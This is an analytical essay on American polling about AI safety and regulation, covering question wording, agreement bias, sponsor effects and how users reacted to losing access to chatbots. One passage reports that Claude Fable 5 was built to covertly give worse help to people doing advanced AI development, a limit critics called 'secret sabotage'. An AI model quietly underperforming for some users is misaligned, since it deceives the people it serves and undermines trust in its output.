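Fathom's sample may have been unusually comfortable with AI. Nearly two-thirds of its respondents used AI at least weekly, whereas only 48 percent of the voters Fox News reached by phone and text a few weeks earlier used it at least monthly. Forty percent of Fathom's respondents were excited about AI, 23 percent were concerned, and most of the rest were both. A sample that comfortable with AI would probably understate support for restrictions.

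The survey also tested costs to taxpayers, according to Axios, but neither Axios nor Fathom's summary gives that result, which would be the most useful one to have. In all the polls with published results, the burden of safety falls on companies, the country or the future. None includes a question about paying five dollars more a month for a safer chatbot, or giving up a feature the respondent already uses.

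### The alternative on offer

The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 10 and 11, 2026 shows how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The institute described three policies to likely voters and asked them to choose between two at a time. With no regulation, only users would be held responsible for illegal acts. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to make bioweapons. A ban would make it illegal to build any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe.

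In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to the ban by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17.

Support for the ban was therefore either 63 percent or 21 percent, depending on the question, although both questions were asked on the same day in almost the same words. The difference means that at least 42 percent of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. Their answers were consistent, because they ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. A newspaper could have quoted a real figure to report either that most voters want to outlaw more powerful AI or that only a fifth do. The institute sensibly interprets the 63 percent more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

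It repeated the exercise with local data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. When the choice was between a data center with no AI-specific rules and a ban, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow the data center. When the data center came with guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose to allow it to be built. That 9-point lead is uncertain because its margin of error is nearly 8 points, based on an effective sample of about 550 after weighting, but the 19-point fall in support for a ban is far too large to be due to chance.

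The institute describes the guardrails as covering safety requirements, security standards, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. The list doesn't include electricity bills, water or noise, the usual complaints of people who live near data centers. Opposition may have fallen because many opponents of data centers really object to AI and would accept the building if somebody controlled what it ran. Or the word "guardrails" may simply have reassured people. The survey can't separate these explanations, but a pollster could by offering one group guardrails on the AI and another group a cap on electricity prices.

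Fathom found an even larger effect when it asked about children's safety. Ninety percent of respondents said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them. But respondents were split when the alternative was to release products faster and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring is also a safety measure, so people who chose it could feel they were still protecting children.

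Changing the alternative can also change who supports caution. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer a careful approach to racing China. In May 2026 they were much less cautious than the older group, with 66 percent putting protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88 percent of voters over 65. A simpler explanation than a shift in opinion over five months, though that could have happened, is that young voters care less than older voters about beating China and more about getting new technology. The parties reversed in a similar way within the AI Policy Institute's survey. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support letting government experts test models for national security risks (65 percent to 56), but less likely to support making companies submit to review (62 percent to 70). Answers to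 the first question may partly reflect opinions of the president, who was a Republican.

### Agreement bias

Some of the highest figures in the June survey come from agree-or-disagree statements. Besides the 86 percent who wanted an off switch, 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

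Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and attribute it to politeness or to the effort of thinking of an objection. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, contains the best-known demonstration. About 60 percent of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a comparable group, nearly as many agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals.

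Agreement bias can inflate a figure like this one by several points, but it probably can't create the majority. Suppose a share *a* of respondents will agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely, with a share *p* of them agreeing. The pollster then records *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. If a fifth of respondents agree with anything, a recorded 86 percent means that 82.5 percent of the sincere respondents want an off switch. For the sincere respondents to be evenly split, 72 percent of the sample would have to be agreeing automatically, which is hard to believe.

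It does more harm when people compare questions in different formats. Support for stopping looks far higher when 82 percent would hold back AI smarter than humans until companies can control it than when 21 percent choose a ban over standards. The two questions set different thresholds, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but most of the gap is probably due to the first question offering no attractive alternative. The statement about Congress has another problem, because it combines two claims but allows only one answer. A voter who thought the risk was exaggerated but wanted Congress to monitor it could not answer accurately.

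### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents may also have had no opinion until the pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and so many people switched sides between interviews that their answers looked random. Converse concluded that a minority held real and stable opinions, while most of the rest answered just to be obliging. When researchers in Cincinnati later asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion.

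John Zaller's account of survey answers in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is more useful for understanding polls about AI and safety than pure guesswork, which would not put 80 percent of people on the same side. Zaller argued that people usually hold a mix of considerations, many of them conflicting, rather than finished opinions, and that they answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. The news, the previous question and the wording of the current one all affect which ones those are.

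An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A man has ten thoughts about AI, seven worrying and three hopeful. When a pollster asks whether the government should slow AI down, he recalls three at random and answers with the majority, so he gives the cautious answer 82 percent of the time. If the pollster mentions China, one of the three thoughts he recalls is certain to be a reason to keep going. He then gives the cautious answer only if the other two are both worrying, which happens 58 percent of the time. If everyone were like him, mentioning China would turn a large majority into a much smaller one, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

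Question order can have the same effect. In the AI Policy Institute's full list of questions, the choice between standards, a ban and no regulation came 26th to 28th. By then respondents had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks more than once, and had just been asked about losing control of AI. Without those earlier questions, voters might well have been less supportive of standards, although it would take a very large effect to overturn 78 to 8.

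Zaller also argued that people who follow politics tend to take up considerations from their own party's leaders. Something like this seems to have happened with trust in AI. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, with Trump in office and hostile to slowing AI down, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans did, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Overall confidence barely changed. The technology itself is unlikely to have reassured one party and alarmed the other by such similar amounts.

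Support for rules held up better. Even after the reversal, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. This suggests that support for rules depends on something more stable than party loyalty, perhaps a general feeling that powerful technologies need supervision. It does not necessarily depend on knowledge of AI. Fifty-nine percent of people in the Rutgers survey said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024, but respondents' answers to a dozen test statements about AI showed a gap between what they knew and what they thought they knew.

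### Who pays for the poll

Organisations that campaign for AI regulation sponsor many of the polls about it. A sponsor can influence a result without faking anything, by choosing the questions, their wording and order, and which figures to headline. But on the basic choice between caution and speed, these organisations' polls show no more support for safety than other polls do, which suggests that sponsorship isn't inflating that support.

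| Poll | Sponsor | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | A university | Safety, or staying at the forefront of innovation | 81% to 14% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | A news channel | Protecting the public, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Gallup | Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to lead in technology | Keeping rules for safety and data security, or developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% to 9% |
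| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The institute, which wants regulation | Safety review, or helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |

The advocates for regulation got the lowest figure for safety. This is partly because 12 percent of their respondents chose "not sure", and perhaps also because their opt-in panel contained more people who like technology. The opposite of Gallup's result would have been more useful to its sponsor, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to strengthen America in its competition with China. Organisations with such different interests all found large majorities for caution, so the choice of sponsor is unlikely to explain the results.

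Fathom has an interest in independent verification, in which outside experts check AI products. Its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, links the survey to state bills that would set up such a system. Two other surveys support the finding. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do so and 37 percent wanted the companies to. The 86 percent in Quinnipiac's poll also endorsed standards that Quinnipiac described as independent.

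The AI Policy Institute's influence as sponsor is more visible in how it presents its figures. Its June report claims that the survey's central questions included the argument against regulation. Many did, but the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation describe the policies without mentioning slower progress or China. When the institute did state the objections to sharing safety standards with other countries, 55 percent supported sharing them and 26 percent were opposed. The report omits this result from its chart showing that support for oversight never falls below 59 percent. According to the heading of another chart, every oversight measure has more than 65 percent support among Republicans, but the report also puts their support for government-led standards at 61 percent.

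The report's claim about data centers is the most misleading. It says that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. Those supporters alone would make up about 51 percent of the sample, but only 47 percent of the sample chose such a data center over a ban. The figures must therefore come from the other pairing, where respondents chose between a data center with guardrails and one without rules, and could not reject both.

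Advocates' figures need the most care when they measure support for an outright halt. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Politico found 48 percent support for a pause, Quinnipiac found 30 percent for stopping, and the AI Policy Institute reported figures of both 63 and 21 percent for a temporary ban. The Future of Life Institute could have got its result without doing anything improper, because it asked about a pause and most people prefer a pause to nothing.

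## What do users do when their access is cut?

Pollsters rarely ask people to give up a chatbot they already use, but a government or company occasionally takes one away. Each time, some users protest and a few look for a way around the block. Their behavior is a form of revealed preference, and it can seem to conflict with polls in which large majorities say they want limits on AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

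On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. For about four weeks, Italians had no access to ChatGPT while people in neighbouring countries still did. Economists call this a natural experiment because events, rather than a researcher, divided people into groups.

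David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website that stores code and publicly records who changes it and when. They measured how Italians' output changed around the ban and subtracted the change in nearby countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. It works only if Italians' output would have changed by the same amount as their neighbours' without the ban.

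Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), came out while the ban was still in force and covered about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Its main finding was that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. That figure is based on one measure, the chance that a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4 percent. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

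A year later the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which instead found no significant overall effect on output. They now had data on over 36,000 users, including some in Spain, and compared four workdays before the ban with four after it. About 23 percent of users did some productive work on an average day, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 4 percent of that figure. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers got slightly slower at routine jobs such as fixing bugs.

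Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. That was plausible in early 2023, and they cite a test in which it got 52 percent of programming questions wrong. But the experience of early 2023 is a poor guide to how a ban would affect programmers now. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished in one day a code conversion that would have taken a whole team over two months.

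In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the ban. Searches about VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on Google's search index on the first workday. Google scales the index separately for each country and period, so the rise doesn't show how many people were looking for a VPN. It faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a VPN or lost interest. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent over the week, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The paper had no daily figures for VPN use, so the share of Italian ChatGPT users who got round the block is unknown.

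The Italian ban is good evidence that some people will go to a little trouble to keep using a chatbot. It is a poor measure of how much they value it, because the ban was easy to evade and other AI tools still worked, including GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology. People who lost every such tool for a year might behave very differently.

### The GPT-4o protests

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and many people liked its warm manner. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. OpenAI reversed the decision within a day and brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred the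 old model's style.

GPT-4o remained available for another six months. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and noted that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were "revolting" again by February 10, but OpenAI retired the model on February 13.

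*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Japanese users also grieved, and *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes one who had "cried all morning".

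Lai also found that 52 percent of posts using words like "forced" or "imposed" talked about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of other posts, although only 31 posts used such words. This fits the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people want a thing more when somebody openly takes away their freedom to have it. If the theory is right, an outcry after a ban can exaggerate how much people valued the product beforehand.

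*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the larger study, covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by content and has not finished checking how reliably it classified the demands, so the shares are approximate. Nearly half the posts that could be sorted made a demand. Of those, 46 percent asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o, and 21 percent opposed the rerouting of conversations, safety mechanisms or similar changes to how the model behaved.

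Only 3.5 percent asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights. This is surprisingly low, because open weights would have solved the protesters' problem permanently. Many may not have known that OpenAI could release the weights, or may have thought it never would. Losing a favourite model does not seem to have led many people to campaign for open ones.

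The protesters were also a tiny share of users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each. Even if ChatGPT had only 500 million users, 6,270 accounts would be one user in 80,000. On the same assumption, the 0.1 percent who still chose GPT-4o would be 500,000 people a day, or roughly 80 for each person who posted under the hashtag. The posts don't show whether the others were heartbroken or didn't mind much. The 0.1 percent also excludes people who missed GPT-4o but didn't pay for a subscription.

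OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with another product, and no law was involved, so the protest also shouldn't be counted as opposition to AI regulation. A person could miss GPT-4o badly and still want the government to test new models before release.

### Age checks and the limits on Claude Fable 5

There seems to be no study of how users reacted to age checks on chatbots. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it had introduced age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18, in most of its markets. In the same announcement, it promised fewer unnecessary refusals, fewer "preachy" answers and more freedom for adults. Users had complained about the refusals and preachiness, but those complaints were about caution in general, so they don't show whether adults resent the age checks.

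Reactions to the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 are better documented. When a user asks about hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be copying the model's abilities to train a rival, Anthropic's software passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. At launch on June 9, 2026, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If these interruptions were random, a person with twenty sessions would have up to a 64 percent chance of at least one, but they probably affected programmers and people with medical questions much more often. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic admits that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate ones. In August it cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent.

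The fiercest complaints were about a limit that affected roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed, deep in a 319-page safety document, that Fable 5 would quietly give worse help to people doing advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers attacked the policy within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limit visible. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said it had hidden the limit because users can't probe a safeguard they don't see, so it could target the limit more narrowly and release the model sooner.

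Much of the anger was about the concealment, though some critics wanted the limit removed. The critics were specialists whose own work was at stake, so their reaction is almost no evidence of what ordinary users think of safeguards. But it does show how quickly a small group can make a company change course. Anthropic gave way within about a day, as OpenAI had over GPT-4o. By contrast, four-fifths of the public can tell pollsters they want stricter safety rules without prompting any immediate change.

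Three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic switched off the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all customers, Fortune (2026) reported. The US Commerce Department had barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic's other models stayed available (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 was back by July 2 with new guardrails, and *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) described developers' reactions as mixed. Reddit users complained that its filters were blocking ordinary programming, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*.

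Researchers could learn more from the suspension than from the Italian ban, because users could not get around the suspension with a VPN. Records at Anthropic and its competitors would show whether customers switched to a weaker Claude model, moved to another company or used less AI, but nobody seems to have published them.

Later spending figures suggest that many businesses could do without Fable 5. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the text these customers processed with Anthropic's models and 11 percent of their spending on those models. Ramp's lead economist concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If that is right, holding back a frontier model for a few months does little harm to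 most customers, even if the keenest ones are angry. The data don't cover consumers, and the businesses might have used Fable 5 much more at a lower price.

### Chinese apps and American worries

Americans' use of Chinese AI seems to contradict their stated concerns about China. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans, and 72 percent rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more out of 10. A few months earlier, DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American stores, despite warnings about privacy and security. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presents these facts together and adds that a third of American adults use TikTok.

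But the people who are worried may not be the ones downloading the app. The 28 percent who rated their concern at 5 or lower represent more than 70 million adults, enough to put an app at the top of the charts. Those charts also reflect new downloads over a short period, and many people try an app only once. By June 2026, Verasight found very few people using DeepSeek. RAND also asked about national leadership, and someone can fear Chinese dominance of AI while thinking that using DeepSeek for everyday tasks does nothing to bring it about.

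People who already use AI are fairly open to Chinese models. The consultancy Artificial Analysis surveyed more than 1,000 AI users worldwide in 2025, and 71 percent of its American respondents and 87 percent of those in the European Union were willing to use one. These respondents probably know more about AI, and like it more, than the general public does. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) reports that more than half of the American and EU respondents would use Chinese models only if they ran on computers outside Chinese control. Open weights make that possible, and many of these users seem to trust the model more than they trust a Chinese company with their data.

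American businesses have moved in the same direction, though slowly. Nolan reports that in July 2026, 6.1 percent of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Some of them presumably use American open models, so the share using Chinese ones is smaller. Harvey, a legal technology company, built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters adapted an Alibaba model for document review that Claude used to do.

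### Hidden attachment or a collective-action problem?

People may value access more than they admit, which could explain the gap between polls and behaviour. Respondents give up nothing by supporting safety in an interview, and they may not realise how much a chatbot matters to them until they lose it. If so, support for restrictions would fall once those restrictions affected people's own tools.

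Another explanation is that people want rules for everyone and, until those rules exist, use whatever is available. Suppose 100 million people use a risky chatbot. Each gets $20 of benefit a month, and each person's use causes $50 of harm a month, spread evenly over all 100 million. Someone who quits alone gives up $20 and avoids far less than a cent of harm, but if everyone quits, each person is $30 better off. So it makes sense for the same person to use the chatbot and to vote for a law against it. Economists call this a collective-action problem. With frontier models, one person quitting may achieve even less, because much of the danger comes from what developers build and release.

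The behaviour described so far is compatible with both explanations. An Italian programmer might have looked for a VPN in April 2023 because they valued ChatGPT more than privacy, or because they favoured strict rules for all of Europe but didn't want to fall behind competitors in France. The DeepSeek downloads are just as ambiguous. The best evidence of hidden attachment is that about a fifth of the #keep4o posts that made demands opposed safety mechanisms or similar interventions, but nobody knows what, if anything, those users had told pollsters beforehand.

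The collective-action explanation seems more likely for most people. It doesn't require them to be mistaken or dishonest about their own views, and in none of these cases did a large share of users visibly object to losing something. Hidden attachment may be common among people who rely on a chatbot for company or income. It is also possible that many users have never connected the chatbot on their phone with the dangers pollsters ask about, in which case they have no conflict and neither explanation is needed.

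Researchers could separate the explanations with a survey experiment that asks a random half of chatbot users about a safety rule removing some features from every company's products, and the other half about a rule removing the same features only from the product they use. People facing a collective-action problem should support the rule that covers everyone much more, while people who mainly want to keep their features should dislike both. Better still, researchers could interview the same users before and after a real loss of access, alongside similar users who kept theirs, to see whether support for rules fell only among those who lost access.

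A stricter test would offer people money to give up their chatbots. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted payment if only they were leaving, but would have paid to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. The effect would probably be smaller for chatbots, which don't become dull when a user's friends quit, but students and office workers do compete with others who use AI. If people wanted $40 to give up their chatbot alone and nearly as much when all their classmates or colleagues gave theirs up too, they would simply like having it. If the second price were close to zero, many of them would be using AI mostly because everyone else does.

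## Do frequent users worry less about AI?

In the United States, frequent users of AI expect less harm to the country than people who never use it. But they are just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy, and most of them still want more regulation. Everyday use may hide the risks of AI, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from using it, because people who like the technology are more likely to take it up.

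### How much do people use AI?

Half of American adults said in March 2026 that they had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), which describes a poll run with the research group Epoch AI. Most of these people used AI lightly. The full results, in Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026), show that 34 percent of these users had used it on one day, 49 percent on two to five days, and 16 percent on six or seven. On their busiest day, 62 percent had done only one or two quick tasks, and 6 percent had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily. So about 8 percent of all adults used AI nearly every day that week, and about 3 percent used it heavily on at least one day.

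Other polls find far more daily use. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, and Rutgers put daily use of AI at 27 percent in July. Much of the difference may come from the word "daily". An office worker who opens ChatGPT from Monday to Friday would probably call that daily use, but Ipsos would count it as two to five days. Estimates of weekly use vary too. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that in May, 65 percent of adults had used an AI platform in the past week. That is 15 points above Ipsos' figure, and two months of growth is unlikely to explain the gap.

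In October, Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,015 adults from a probability panel in the first round of a monthly poll. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the highest possible answer is now "5 or more days", which puts people who use AI Monday to Friday in the top group. That is closer to what most people mean by regular use, but it makes the October figures for frequent use hard to compare with those from March.

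### Outlook and regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed American figures on how opinions about AI differ with use. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, questioned a probability panel of 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19. It had interviewed 1,241 of them in February or March.

The center groups people by how often they used or interacted with AI in the past month. The 253 non-users never did, the 583 light users did so once or twice or "a few times", and the 483 heavy users did so "many times" or almost every day. The "heavy" label is broad, since someone who asks a chatbot a question every few days might well answer "many times".

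| Share of each group | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect it to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Say it has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Say it has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Expect a negative effect on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
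| Expect a negative effect on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Expect a negative effect on children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, but only 8 points less likely to say that government had done too little. Because the groups are small, each gap has a margin of error of 9 to 10 points. The first gap is well outside that margin, but the second could be close to zero.

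The contrast makes sense because a person can think AI is worth having and still want tighter rules for it. Among heavy users, 63 percent wanted more regulation and only 29 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, so at least 34 percent wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect. A favourable view of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone would oppose restrictions on it.

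Like the questions about slowing AI down, however, the regulation question doesn't measure how far people want to go. A non-user who wants to ban chatbots and a heavy user who wants labels on AI-generated pictures would both answer "too little", so the two groups could disagree much more about specific laws than an 8-point gap suggests. Still, heavy users don't broadly oppose regulation. Those who didn't want more of it mostly thought the present amount was about right, and only 6 percent thought there was too much.

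Party affiliation predicts support for more regulation better than frequency of AI use does, but the reverse is true for expectations of harm. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the country, a much smaller gap than the one between non-users and heavy users. They were 22 points more likely to say that government had done too little, though some of them may have been judging the Trump administration as much as the technology.

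As many heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country as a positive one. They differed most from non-users in how much good they thought AI might do. In the spring round, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users, and 36 percent expected it to make government services more effective, compared with 12 percent. In the summer round, 44 percent of heavy users and 14 percent of non-users expected it to improve education.

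The center's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), concludes that people more familiar with AI have a better view of its effect on the country, but not of its effect on their own neighbourhood, data or job. This holds for the totals in the table and for opposition to a local data center, which varies only between 60 and 64 percent. It holds less well for severity, because heavy users worry about the same things as everyone else but expect milder harm. Only 26 percent of heavy users expected a "very negative" effect on jobs, compared with 41 percent of non-users. For privacy, the figures were 39 and 51 percent.

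Among people with jobs, worry about losing work to AI hardly varies with use. In the spring round, 42 percent of heavy users with jobs and 46 percent of non-users with jobs feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, a difference well within the margin of error. When people without jobs are included, the figures were 31 percent of heavy users and 26 percent of non-users, but 43 percent of the non-users weren't working.

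Two other polls suggest that concern is common among users. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. This gap is much smaller than Annenberg's, probably because the polls asked different questions. People can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm, so many of those whom Annenberg counts as hopeful would also say they are worried. Rutgers also used an opt-in online sample, whose non-users may be unusually comfortable with technology. *Views of AI and Data Centers*, by Navigator Research, a polling group that advises progressives, found that 60 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, including majorities of both users and non-users.

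The gap Rutgers found between what people know about AI and what they think they know is wider among daily users. Eighty-two percent of them said they understood the basics, far more than in the population as a whole, but they got only 49 percent of the test statements right, compared with 48 percent for all adults. Greater knowledge of the technology therefore probably doesn't explain why frequent users are more hopeful.

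The true gap may also be smaller than 25 points. In February and March, 46 percent of non-users and 34 percent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, a gap of 12 points. Each estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could have been near 20 points both times. Some of the increase also came from non-users making up their minds, as the share who weren't sure fell from 23 to 15 percent.

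### Who becomes a heavy user?

None of this shows that using AI makes people less worried, because those who already like it are the most likely to start using it. *Beyond Acceptance*, a study of Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, found that positive attitudes to AI and earlier use of other smart technology both predicted who adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures.

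A hypothetical town of 100 people shows how large a gap this can create, even if using AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose 40 of them like new technology, and 20 percent of that group expect AI to do harm. Among the other 60 people, 60 percent expect harm. If 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second become heavy users, 36 percent of heavy users will expect harm, compared with 51 percent of everyone else, a gap of 15 points.

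Worry can also keep people away from AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses British government surveys of about 9,000 adults from 2023 and 2024 to examine whether women's greater concern about AI's effects on society goes with using it less. Because the government interviewed different people each year, the researchers matched people from the first year with similar people from the second. This helps separate real changes from differences in who answered, but it can't show whether a particular woman was worried before she decided not to use AI.

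The Annenberg center reports that the gap in outlook between the groups remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When it analyzed how much people had heard about AI alongside how much they had used it, only use was associated with a less negative outlook. This makes it less likely that heavy users are more hopeful simply because they follow the news or went to university.

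The gap between users and non-users would probably be somewhat larger if every age group used AI equally. Americans aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be heavy users, and 42 percent of them expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30 percent of people over 65, who were the least likely to be heavy users. Heavy users therefore come disproportionately from the more pessimistic age groups.

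Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. Political trust, which isn't on the center's list, may also matter. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People who generally trusted political institutions, especially the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. If they are also more willing to try a chatbot, trust could explain some of the gap that seems to come from use.

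Some people, however, use AI because they have to. In the Rutgers survey, 31 percent of employed adults said their job required it. They would make a useful comparison, because an enthusiast and a sceptic in the same office may have to use the same software. They still differ from other workers in occupation and probably in pay, so a researcher would need to compare similar workplaces, only some of which had introduced AI.

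### Following the same people over time

Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, can help rule out other explanations. A person's schooling and temperament change little in a few months, so they can't easily explain a shift in views that occurs when the person starts using AI more. The Annenberg center has suitable data, because it asked the same 1,241 people twice how often they used AI and what effect they expected it to have on the country. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66 for use and 0.64 for expected effect. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, so many people must have changed on each question. The center's published tables don't show whether people who began using AI more also became more hopeful.

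*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Over that time, they reported becoming more dependent on AI, and both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. If this is typical, regular users may gradually stop having strong feelings about AI in either direction. But the sample was very small, and the analysis of these shifts had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so the participants' feelings might have faded because AI was no longer new.

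*From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt) reports on a larger American panel, surveyed six times from late 2024 to mid-2025 about their favourite chatbot. The questions covered how useful and how creepy people found it, how much they trusted it, and which tasks they would hand over. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434, a serious loss for this purpose because people who had gone off AI may have been the most likely to drop out. The listed measures also don't include views on regulation. European researchers may be able to do better with panel surveys that cover both AI use and attitudes, such as the one described in April by CESSDA (2026), a network of social science data archives.

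National trends don't suggest that using AI greatly reduces worry about it. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 percent in late 2024 to 72 percent in summer 2026. If starting to use AI made people 25 points less negative, that 22-point rise should have made the country about 5 points less negative, other things being equal. Instead, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent, and confidence in it barely changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll also reported in March 2026 that use was rising while views of AI were becoming more negative.

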